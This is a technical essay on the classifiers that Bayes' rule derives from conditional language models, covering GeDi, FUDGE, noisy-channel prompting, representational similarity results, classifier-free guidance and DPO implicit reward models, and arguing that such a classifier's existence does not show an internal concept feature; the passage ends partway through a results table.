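# Implied classifiers and internal concept representations in language models

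## What classifier does Bayes' rule give us?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Many language models can also generate text with a requested attribute, such as positive sentiment, toxicity or formality, when given a label such as "positive review". Such a model defines a classifier. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities it assigns to a review under the labels "positive" and "negative" into a probability that the review is positive. The more probable the review is under "positive" relative to "negative", the higher the result. This calculation is the model's implied classifier, which many papers call an implicit classifier. It requires only the model's outputs, so anyone can do it without looking inside the network. Whether the network represents the attribute internally is a separate, harder question.

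### Text probabilities and activations

Most current language models work by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score a text that already exists, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur:

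p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A conditional language model does the same with an attribute a held fixed, which gives p(x | a). The attribute can be given as a label, a control code or an ordinary prompt. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a well-known early example, CTRL, which has 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each stretch of training text began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. Given the opening words "A knife", the trained model continued with a frightened scream under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the Reviews code.

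CTRL turns each token into a list of 1,280 numbers and passes the lists through 48 layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last list to calculate a score for each of roughly 250,000 vocabulary entries, then converts the scores into probabilities. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, which change with every input, unlike its parameters, which are fixed after training. An internal feature is a unit, a direction or some other pattern in the activations whose value varies with an attribute. For example, a number in layer 20 that was high for favourable reviews and low for hostile ones would be an internal feature for sentiment.

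Bayes' rule uses none of this, only the probabilities that come out at the end.

### The calculation

Write p(a, x) for the probability that a text has attribute a and consists of exactly the words x. Two factorisations of it are available:

p(a, x) = p(a) · p(x | a) = p(x) · p(a | x)

Dividing by p(x) isolates the quantity of interest. And p(x) is just the total probability of the text across all the attributes it might have, so

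p(a | x) = p(x | a) p(a) / Σ p(x | a′) p(a′)

where the sum runs over every alternative a′, including a itself. The term p(a) is the prior, the probability of the attribute before anyone sees the text. The term p(x | a) is the likelihood, which the conditional language model supplies. The result, p(a | x), is the posterior.

With two alternatives a tidier version exists. Divide the posterior for one by the posterior for the other, and the denominator disappears. Then take logarithms:

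log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = log [p(x | a) / p(x | b)] + log [p(a) / p(b)]

The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio. Because a text's probability is a product over tokens, this ratio is a sum with one term per token, so a program can keep a running total as the text goes by. (Close relatives of it turn up in classifier-free guidance, a way to strengthen a prompt's effect on a generator, and in implicit reward models, which score responses by comparing two language models.)

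For example, suppose the words "good", "bad" and "film" have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 under the positive label, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under the negative label. Word order doesn't matter. Someone considers the two labels equally likely, then reads the review "good film good".

| Text so far | Probability if positive | Probability if negative | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
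| good | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| good film | 0.18 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.75 |
| good film good | 0.054 | 0.006 | 9 | 0.90 |

Each "good" triples the odds. The word "film" has the same probability in both lists, so its ratio is 1, its log ratio is 0, and it doesn't change the odds however often it occurs. The review "good film bad" would leave the probability at its starting value of 0.5.

The same rule applies to a neural language model, but each term in the sum now uses the token's probability given the tokens before it. This means "good" can count in favour of the negative label when it follows "not".

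### From word counts to language models

The word-list example is a naive Bayes classifier. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace the algorithm to Maron, who devised it in 1961 to assign subject categories to documents. They credit Mosteller and Wallace with the first use of Bayesian inference to classify text, in 1964. They call naive Bayes a generative classifier because it models how each class would produce the text. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression, instead learns p(a | x) directly from labelled examples.

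Taddy (2015), in *Document Classification by Inversion of Distributed Language Representations*, applied this trick to learned language representations. Taddy pointed out that any language model whose training amounts to fitting a probability model can be turned into a classifier with Bayes' rule. To demonstrate this, Taddy sorted 230,000 Yelp reviews by star rating and fitted a separate Word2Vec model to each of the five groups. Word2Vec is a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. It does not give a probability for a whole document, so Taddy built an approximate one from word pairs. Taddy then scored each new review under all five models and used Bayes' rule with equal priors to turn the scores into probabilities for one to five stars.

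Inversion misclassified 9.9% of 23,000 new reviews when separating one or two stars from three or more, and 43.5% when naming the exact rating. Logistic regression on counts of words and short phrases, a discriminative method, did slightly better on both tasks, at 8.4% and 41.0%, and slightly worse on a three-way split. Logistic regression also rated many one-star reviews as positive, and only the inverted models gave probabilities that rose clearly with the true rating. Taddy did not claim that inversion would always beat a purpose-built tool, and these results would not have supported that claim.

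Recent papers using this method show that an implied classifier can work well, sometimes better than the alternatives. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one GPT-2 model per author and assigns each disputed text to the author whose model predicts it best. This identified all eight authors correctly. In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues used a single transformer (the standard architecture for language models), put the label at the front of the text, and ran the model once per candidate label. They trained all their models from scratch on nine datasets. Their 12-layer generative classifiers beat a discriminative one when labelled data was scarce, but among one-layer models the discriminative classifier did better as the amount of data grew.

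### Steering one model with another

The best-known practical use of this calculation is GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) built to control what a large model writes. They fine-tuned a conditional language model of 345 million parameters with a pair of opposite control codes, such as positive and negative, and used it to guide GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

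At every step, the guide runs twice in parallel on the text so far, once with each code, and each pass gives a probability for every possible next token. GeDi adds the logarithms of these probabilities to the running totals and applies Bayes' rule to get, for each candidate token, the posterior probability that the text has the wanted attribute if that token comes next. It then multiplies the large model's probabilities by these posteriors, raised to a power, and discards the candidates that score worst. An ordinary left-to-right classifier would need a separate pass for each candidate, or more than 20,000 passes for a typical vocabulary.

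GPT2-XL took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 0.095 seconds with GeDi guiding it. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), an earlier method that shifts the large model's activations toward an attribute through repeated gradient steps, took 3.116 seconds per token, about 33 times as long as GeDi.

Cancellation also helped here. The guide had learned sentiment from movie reviews, and when it continued book chapters by itself, human raters found that more than half of the results resembled movie reviews. When the same model guided GPT2-XL toward positive text, 2% did. A word like "cinematic" is likely under both codes, so it mostly drops out of the comparison, as "film" did in the toy example, and what remains is closer to sentiment.

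GeDi's formula is not plain Bayes, however. Krause and colleagues divide each log-probability by the number of tokens so far, t, and multiply by a scale α that the guide learns in training:

log-odds = (α / t) × log-likelihood ratio + log prior odds

They report that this made generation more robust for texts of varying length. This may be because a sum of log-ratios tends to grow with the text. Once a toy review contains twenty more "good"s than "bad"s, the posterior is so close to 1 that adding a "good" or a "bad" gives values less than one part in a billion apart, so the guide has almost no basis for choosing between them. Dividing by length keeps the posterior from getting so close to 1 that further words barely change it.

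The rescaled number is no longer the model's posterior. With α set to 1 in the toy example, "good" alone gives 0.75, "good film" gives 0.63, and "good film good" gives 0.68, where plain Bayes gave 0.90. The word "film" no longer cancels out, and instead pulls the result toward 0.5. Rescaling changes the margin between two attributes, but it can change which one comes out ahead only if their priors are unequal.

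Krause and colleagues also added a second training objective that rewards the guide for correct classification. This made the guide a more accurate classifier but a somewhat worse predictor of text. A guide trained only on the ordinary language-modelling objective steered sentiment at least as strongly, so its implied classifier was useful without any classification training. Texts it steered toward positive sentiment scored 3.85 for positivity on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the guide trained on both objectives and 3.18 for unguided GPT2-XL.

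FUDGE, or Future Discriminators for Generation, comes at the problem from the other side. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, begin with an unconditional model and this identity, in which ∝ means "proportional to":

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far plus next token)

The base model supplies the first factor. For the second, Yang and Klein train a separate classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled according to its finished version, so that it learns to predict from a few opening words whether a sentence will be formal. They use Bayes' rule to turn a classifier into a conditional language model, the reverse of what GeDi does. They also follow the rule more closely than GeDi, whose classifier term was raised to a power of 30. Yang and Klein note that the equivalent change in their method, multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant, could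 strengthen the effect, but they don't make it because it would break the factorisation.

Checking every candidate is slow, so FUDGE checks only the 200 most likely at each step. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) cut that to ten and still measured about 2 seconds per example on a toxicity task, compared with 0.23 for the base model. They instead gave the language model a second output layer and trained it to classify all the candidates at once, which took 0.32 seconds. FUDGE and DIRECTOR both contain a component trained to output the attribute's probability, whereas in GeDi a program has to compute that probability by comparing two passes.

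### What the analyst supplies

The model provides the likelihoods, but whoever does the calculation chooses the alternatives and the prior, and both choices can greatly change the answer.

Suppose the analyst adds a third word list for neutral reviews, with "good" and "bad" at 0.2 each and "film" at 0.6. The review "good film good" has probability 0.024 under this list. With equal priors over the three labels, the posterior for positive falls from 0.90 to 0.64, though the original two lists haven't changed. The ratio of positive to negative is still 9, which is one reason to prefer ratios when comparing models. Posteriors also add up to 1 over the labels considered, even if all of them fit badly, so a classifier built from eight author models will assign a ninth author's essay to one of the eight, possibly with high confidence.

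The prior matters just as much. If only one review in ten is positive, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio of 9 gives "good film good" a posterior of 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin take the prior from the share of each class in the training data. Taddy used equal priors for the five star ratings, which put a prior of 0.6 on "three stars or more", although about 80% of the Yelp reviews were in that range.

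GeDi's prior was set by hand to fix a problem with its output, and is not an estimate of how much text is non-toxic. When the team used GeDi to make GPT2-XL less toxic, some samples stopped mid-sentence. They thought this was probably because the guide could not confidently rate a text as non-toxic until it had ended, which favoured ending early. They sensibly fixed this by adding a bias of 2 in favour of "non-toxic". If the bias for "toxic" stays at zero, that amounts to a prior of about 0.88 for "non-toxic".

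### Prompts in place of trained labels

A general-purpose model may have no control codes, only prompts. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used the sentences "It was great" and "It was terrible" to represent the labels, and used GPT-2 to compute the probability of a review after each. They assumed equal priors and, like Krause and colleagues, normalised for length. They compared this with the direct method, which puts the review first and computes the probability of each sentence after it.

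The two routes gave different classifiers. On a standard set of movie-review sentences, with no worked examples in the prompt, the direct route averaged 63.0% accuracy over four wordings of the labels and fell to 51.1% with the worst wording, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The Bayes route averaged 77.1% and never fell below 74.8%. Correcting the direct score for how probable each verdict was without any review raised its average accuracy to 80.3%.

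If every probability came from one joint distribution, a direct answer and a Bayes answer with the matching prior would agree. They can disagree because the Bayes route scores a string with the verdict before the review, while the direct route scores one with the verdict after it. A left-to-right model does define a single distribution over whole strings, but as *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) points out, an arbitrary collection of conditional probabilities may fit no joint distribution. Trained labels avoid most of this problem because the label and the text come as a pair from one body of data, and the model learns one conditional of that data's distribution. "It was great" is not such a label. On the web it precedes many kinds of text, including accounts of holidays, and the model estimates how likely the review is as a continuation of that phrase.

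The classifier given by Bayes' rule can disagree with the model's direct predictions whatever prior we choose. Suppose a review is one word, either "good" or "bad", and a model gives "good" a probability of 0.9 after "It was great" and 0.1 after "It was terrible". The likelihood ratios for the two reviews are then 9 and 1/9, so their posterior odds must differ by a factor of 81 under any prior. Suppose also that when the review comes first, the same model gives "It was great" a probability of 0.6 after "good" and 0.4 after "bad", with "It was terrible" taking the remainder each time. Those odds differ by a factor of only 2.25.

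Real models show milder versions of this. In *ConTestS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) had models fill in two missing words in either order. Both orders should give the same joint probability, but every model they examined failed this test. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested the log-odds formula. They took a statement, such as one expressing a liking for social observers, and measured how much more likely it was after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" than after the same sentence with Shakespeare. They then compared this log-likelihood ratio with how far the statement shifted the model's log-odds between the two authors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.74 over 6,460 comparisons. But the shift was typically less than half of what Bayes' rule requires (a slope of 0.46, where 1 would be perfect), and in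 about a quarter of cases it was in the wrong direction. The correlation rose with model size, though the largest model in the study had only about 15 billion parameters.

Current frontier models do much better on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for an event's probability and, in separate calls, for the pieces that should add up to it, a sum of the same form as the denominator in Bayes' rule. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the sum was within about two percentage points of the direct answer on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed inconsistencies that persisted after rewording. The models wrote out these probabilities as answers, usually after hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. An implied classifier instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the review's words after a prompt. A model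 could do well on Potash's test even if its text probabilities disagreed with its stated ones.

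## Why does the classifier's existence not show an internal feature?

Since a conditional language model defines a sentiment classifier, we might expect something inside the model to keep track of sentiment. That may be true of a given model, but the classifier's existence doesn't show it:

1. The implied classifier depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to texts, together with the alternatives and the prior that the analyst chooses.
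2. Networks with different internal mechanisms can assign the same probabilities.
3. The existence of the classifier therefore cannot tell us which mechanism a network uses, or whether any internal feature varies with the attribute.

The claim about output probabilities follows directly from Bayes' rule, but the claim about different mechanisms needs more argument and is sometimes false for a network's last layer.

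### Where the comparison happens

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) put a special class token at the start of each text. Like Kasa and colleagues, they ran their language model once per class.

Suppose the classes are positive and negative reviews. In the run that starts with the "positive" token, the network predicts the words of a review already labeled positive, so it doesn't have to work out the review's sentiment. Its activations probably do reflect the label, but the analyst supplied that label, and it stays the same however hostile the review is. The posterior depends on the totals from both runs, which the analyst's program combines because neither run has access to the other's total.

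The existence of GeDi's classifier doesn't show an internal feature either, even when Krause and colleagues trained the guide model to classify. They calculated the extra training objective from the outputs of both runs, so it rewards a sharper contrast between those outputs and doesn't require either run to represent the posterior internally.

A network might still estimate the review's sentiment internally, for instance because that helps it predict the next word, but the calculation would work without that estimate.

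### Two separate models

The two runs don't have to come from the same network. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* tests its method on the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. One small GPT-2 was trained only on Baum's Oz books and another only on Thompson's. The Thompson model predicted the disputed book better, which matches the scholars' attribution.

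It is hard to say where this Baum-or-Thompson classifier is. Someone could run the Baum model, write down its score, delete the model, and then run the Thompson model, and the classifier would work just as well. Some number inside the Thompson model might have different values for the two authors' prose, but the method doesn't rely on it.

The original inference was about one conditional model, but these two models can easily be joined into one. A switch at the front sends the text to one network when the label is "Baum" and to the other when it is "Thompson". The result is a single conditional language model with a single set of parameters and the same implied classifier as before. The switch is the only part built to distinguish Baum from Thompson, and it responds only to the label, not to the text.

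### A lookup table

A conditional language model could also be a table that lists the probabilities of the next word for every label and every possible text so far. For texts up to some maximum length, such a table could reproduce any language model's outputs exactly, so it would have the same implied classifier even though it would have no activations.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts a 1981 thought experiment in which Ned Block imagined a machine similar to this table. The machine, now usually called Blockhead, converses as well as an adult human by retrieving replies that a team of researchers wrote in advance. Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

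Nobody could build such a machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table covering every 100-word conversation over a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that tables don't extend to new cases, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. The paper concludes that it is highly implausible that language models work as lookup tables for the abilities it discusses.

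This is a good reason to think that real language models aren't giant tables of whole texts. But it relies on facts about size and performance on new inputs, which don't follow from the existence of an implied classifier. It also doesn't show that a model has a sentiment feature. The two word lists used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule are compact and handle new texts. They contain six numbers in total and can classify every review written with their three words, including about 5 × 10⁴⁷ reviews of a hundred words each. Yet they keep no record of the text so far, since the probability of each word is the same whatever came before it.

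### Labels that mean nothing

Bayes' rule gives a posterior for any label, whether or not the label names anything. Suppose an analyst puts "Type 7" in front of a review, then "Type 8", and records the probability of the review each time. If the model ignores the label, the posterior equals the prior. But the two numerals appeared in somewhat different contexts in the training data, so the probabilities will probably differ a little. If "Type 7" makes each word just 1% more probable on average than "Type 8" does, then with equal priors the posterior for "Type 7" is about 0.993 after 500 words. The classifier reaches this high posterior even though the labels have no meaning that could make it correct or incorrect.

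After training a guide on only four topics, Krause and colleagues could steer text toward new topics by using a keyword as the control code. The formula works the same way for these useful keywords as for "Type 7", so only a test against real examples can show that the keywords correspond to something real.

We could fairly restrict the inference to classifiers that are accurate on new texts. This would rule out meaningless labels, but not the pair of author models, which are accurate on unseen books. Accuracy on the training texts wouldn't be enough to rule out meaningless labels, because a large enough model could memorise labels assigned by coin toss and classify those texts almost perfectly.

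### Can the same outputs come from different networks?

So far the alternatives have been artificial. For two ordinary neural networks, there is a theorem that limits how different they can be.

Write f(x) for the last list of numbers that a language model computes for the text so far, and g(y) for a stored list belonging to the vocabulary token y. The token's score is f(x) · g(y), the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and its probability is

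p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known result about models of this form. Suppose two of them have lists f(x) of the same length and give exactly the same probabilities for every text and every token. Suppose also that one of them satisfies a "diversity" condition, which roughly means that it makes use of every dimension available. Then the last-layer activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If a linear probe can read sentiment from one model's last layer, a matching probe can read it from the other's.

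The claim that different mechanisms can give the same probabilities therefore fails for the last layer of such models. This has a limited effect on the argument, because the theorem doesn't constrain the earlier layers, and the two networks needn't even share an architecture. The theorem also requires the two models to give the same full next-token distribution after every text. The implied classifier uses only the probabilities of the words that occur, and only their ratio between labels, so two models can share an implied classifier and still give the word "film" different probabilities.

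Separately trained models almost never agree exactly, and near agreement guarantees much less than exact agreement does. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the average gap between two sets of probabilities, while no linear map relates their last layers. Their construction shuffles which tokens have similar lists g(y), then scales those lists up until nearly all the probability goes to the top token. The models then differ only on tokens to which both assign extremely low probability, and such tokens hardly affect KL divergence.

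A follow-up shows this happening in trained networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained "teacher" networks to identify both the class of a bird in a picture, out of 33, and an attribute with 33 possible values, such as crest colour. They then trained "student" networks to copy the teachers' output probabilities. Students trained to minimise KL divergence named the class correctly 93% of the time, against 91% for their teachers. But a linear probe identified the attribute 92% of the time from the teachers' activations and only 6% of the time from these students' activations, where guessing would give 3%. The probe reached 72% to 75% on students trained to match the scores behind the probabilities (logits), which gives unlikely classes more weight.

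These were image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Trained networks may also usually be more alike than in the worst case, since wider networks had more similar representations in the 2025 paper's synthetic experiments.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a vivid example of different mechanisms producing matching outputs. It examines small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs a colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Recording one neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, so a researcher can see everything each neuron does.

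One of these networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. They chose their favourites from a set of 15, and the site mutated those to make the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in an ordinary layered form without changing its computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method, and its skull looks identical to the original.

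The networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetric. Its neurons show irregular patterns that combine into a symmetric skull only at the end. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another.

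They confirmed the difference by sweeping single weights through a range of values and redrawing the picture. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, another makes the skull wink, and most changes keep the face symmetric. In the trained network, the sweeps smear and distort the image. The trained network's organisation might have been in combinations of neurons, so they also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any particular set of neurons. The result was the same, and it also held for images of a butterfly and an apple.

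Symmetry in the skull pictures is analogous to sentiment in a review. The two finished pictures measure as equally symmetrical, but only one of the networks has a unified mechanism for symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but behaving differently under intervention.

This result is weak evidence about language models. Each network learned a single picture, and none was a transformer or trained on text. Kumar and colleagues themselves call the analogy imperfect, and they suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to discover symmetry. They compared a network bred by people with one trained by gradient descent. Nearly all language models are trained by gradient descent, so two of them may differ less than the two skull networks do. A mechanism can also be fractured but still present. A language model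 could handle sentiment in several disconnected pieces, each of which varies with the sentiment of the text.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on behaviour and on other people's studies. GPT-3, for example, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They note that this could mean either that its arithmetic had become unified or that the same fragmented mechanism covered more cases, and that we can't tell which from the answers alone.

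### Guidance without a classifier

Diffusion models, which generate images, can behave as if they were following a classifier when no such classifier exists.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image z, which amounts to estimating the gradient of log p(z), the direction in which z would become more probable. To make the image fit a label c more closely, earlier researchers trained a separate classifier on noisy images and added its gradient at every step.

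Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They trained one network both with labels and, by dropping the label at random, without them. At each step they run it twice and combine the two noise estimates ε:

guided estimate = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

where w sets the strength of the guidance. The idea comes from Bayes' rule. The implied classifier p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z), so the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of log p(z | c) minus the gradient of log p(z). Subtracting one noise estimate from the other should therefore point toward images that the implied classifier would assign to c.

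That would be correct if the estimates were exact. But the network outputs a direction at each point separately, and nothing in its design ensures that the directions are the gradient of a single function. For example, arrows that all point clockwise around a pond on a hillside can't all point uphill, because anyone who followed them would return to the starting point at a greater height. The network's directions can have the same problem, and then they aren't the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans note that the difference between the learned estimates is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any classifier.

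The method still works well. On images of 128 × 128 pixels, a small amount of guidance improved FID, a measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 7.27 to 2.43 (lower is better). An earlier model that used a real classifier scored 2.97. The new method runs its network twice per step, so halving the number of steps makes the speeds comparable. With half as many steps, it scored 3.04.

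Diffusion models can still classify. Li and colleagues label an image by running a diffusion model with each candidate label and choosing the one that gives the smallest error in predicting added noise. Each label gets a single error value, so the labels can always be ranked. The problem arises only when the guidance directions are treated as a classifier's gradient. This is not a difference between images and text, since *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to an autoregressive image model, which builds up an image in sequence much as a language model builds up a text.

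A language model never has the pond problem, because it outputs positive probabilities that sum to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the text's probability under each label, so Bayes' rule always defines a posterior over the labels. This is true of every conditional language model, including an untrained one with random weights. The classifier's existence is therefore not evidence for an internal feature. We would find the classifier whether or not the feature was there, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the word "film" in the earlier example.

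### What an accurate classifier does show

The classifier's accuracy on new texts, unlike its existence, can show that the model's parameters carry information about how the attribute affects text. A class token is an arbitrary symbol, so if the model's probabilities under two such tokens correctly separate reviews it has never seen, the connection between the tokens and the wording of reviews must come from the parameters.

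Li and colleagues explain why training would teach a class-conditional model more about the text than it teaches a discriminative classifier. A discriminative classifier can label most examples correctly using a few shortcuts, such as particular words, and then has little left to learn from them. A class-conditional model has to predict the entire text, so any effect of the label on the wording can improve its predictions. They tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Their class-conditional model was less accurate overall than a standard discriminative classifier (79.8% against 90.6%), but more accurate on the group of comments that each handled worst (61.4% against 53.3%). Li and colleagues write that such models learn all the "features" of the input, meaning properties of the text. The experiment doesn't show how the model represents these properties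 in its activations.

High accuracy also doesn't show which properties of the text the information concerns. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, new models trained with all function words (such as "the" and "of") masked could still reliably distinguish six of the eight authors. Models trained with everything except function words masked could distinguish five.

### Stored information and changing states

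*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something is simply a matter of carrying information about it, then even memorised data qualifies. In this sense, if a model's parameters hold accurate information about how sentiment affects text, the model represents sentiment, and so does a sheet of paper with the two word lists on it.

An internal feature must vary with the review being read. Parameters can't, because they don't change after training, so storing information in the parameters is different from having an internal feature. In the word-list example, the lists store the information, while the analyst keeps the running total of log-ratios, which changes as the review is read.

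Because parameters affect the output only through activations, one might expect information about sentiment to appear in the activations as the network processes a review, and in a sense it does. The activations change when the word "good" arrives, and since "good" is more common in positive reviews, some pattern in them will correlate with sentiment. But this happens in an untrained network too, simply because different words produce different activations, so the implied classifier isn't the cause. To track the sentiment of a whole review, a network needs activations that depend on the overall sentiment of the earlier words, even when the current word is "film".

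## Does the implied classifier behave as if the model had the concept?

We can test an implied classifier by its behaviour, without looking inside the model. If the model has a concept of the attribute, the classifier should give the same verdict to texts that mean the same thing. For example, a classifier for favourable reviews should treat "good film" and "fine picture" alike. The classifier should also agree with the model's answers to direct questions about the attribute.

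### A reward made of probabilities

The most thorough test concerns an unusual attribute, being the response that people prefer. Developers train chat models on pairs of responses to one prompt, where a person has marked one response as better. Many first train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the chat model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. The trained model then defines a reward itself:

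r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the trained model, π_ref is a reference model (normally a copy of the model from before this training), and β is a positive constant. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this an implicit reward model.

It is an implied classifier in another form. Suppose that π writes what π_ref would write if we kept only the responses that people prefer, so that π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x, preferred). Then Bayes' rule gives

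r(x, y) = β · log p(preferred | x, y) − β · log p(preferred | x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. It reflects how often the reference model's responses to that prompt are good, and it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The usual derivation of DPO has a normalising constant, Z(x), in the same place. *GIFT* (2025) notes that this constant is intractable, which is why DPO needs pairs of responses. Because the term varies between prompts, rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. With β = 1, a response that people are certain to prefer gets a reward of 0.7 if half of the reference model's responses are good, and 4.6 if one in a hundred is.

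Training on pairs doesn't guarantee that π matches this ideal for responses it has never seen.

### Yes, certainly

Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones. An explicit reward model runs the language model over the prompt and the response, takes the last layer's list of numbers h, and computes the score u · h, where u is a list of weights learned in training. The two kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss:

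loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the reward for the preferred response y⁺ rises relative to the reward for the rejected response y⁻. Only the formula for the reward differs.

In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred response always agreed, in one of four wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected one disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly, both for those prompts and for 40 new ones. Razin and colleagues then reworded the responses, using phrases such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

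The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models were right 2.2% of the time on the training prompts and 1.9% on the new ones, averaged over four small language models. Guessing would give 50%. The implicit models almost always ranked disagreement higher, so their implied classifier had not learned agreement.

A third kind of reward model adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on the same pairs, it too ranked all the paraphrases correctly. A model can therefore pass this test with its ordinary word outputs if it answers a question about the response.

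### Why the wording matters

A language model scores a candidate token y as f(x) · g(y), where f(x) comes from the text so far and g(y) is stored for that token. When responses are one word long, an implicit model has the same activations for every candidate, because it scores the word before processing it, so only g(y) differs. If training changes only the output weights, training on "yes" over "no" changes g(yes) and g(no) but not g(certainly) or g(nope), so the reward gap between "certainly" and "nope" stays at zero. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% in this setting, however well the network's activations separate agreement from disagreement.

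An explicit model processes the word first, then applies the same list u to every response. Whatever raises the score of "yes" also raises the score of any word that produces similar activations.

In longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues show that a training step changes a new response's reward through a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. A matching pair in similar contexts moves the new reward in the same direction. A pair of different tokens can move it the opposite way, particularly if each was likely in the other's place. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and "no" 0.2. By their formula, a small step that only raises "yes" lowers the log-probability of "certainly" almost twice as fast as that of "no". The synonym loses more because it was the stronger competitor.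 (Lowering the rejected response at the same time can offset some of this.)

The first words may also have contributed, since two of the four rejected wordings and both new ways of agreeing began with "My". With only four new sentences, we can't tell how far below chance other paraphrases would fall.

Razin and colleagues also examined the original language models, before any reward training. They fitted a linear boundary to the activations for the training responses and checked which side the paraphrases fell on. In models already trained to follow instructions, all the paraphrases fell on the correct side, and in the others about 97% did. A small classifier trained on the activations could distinguish agreeing from disagreeing, even though the implicit reward models made from these same language models failed. A poor implied classifier is therefore weak evidence that the information is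 missing from the model's activations.

Both kinds of reward model learned from labelled pairs, which limits what we can conclude about the original model. The explicit model's success shows that training could find a useful direction in the activations, but the original model may not have used that direction. The implicit model's failure also doesn't show that the original model lacked a good implied classifier. The original model might have rated "certainly" far above "nope" when given a prompt that asks for agreement, before anyone trained it on four fixed sentences.

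### Ordinary responses and new subjects

Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with more realistic data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs of chat responses and another on 1,000 pairs of solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
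| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
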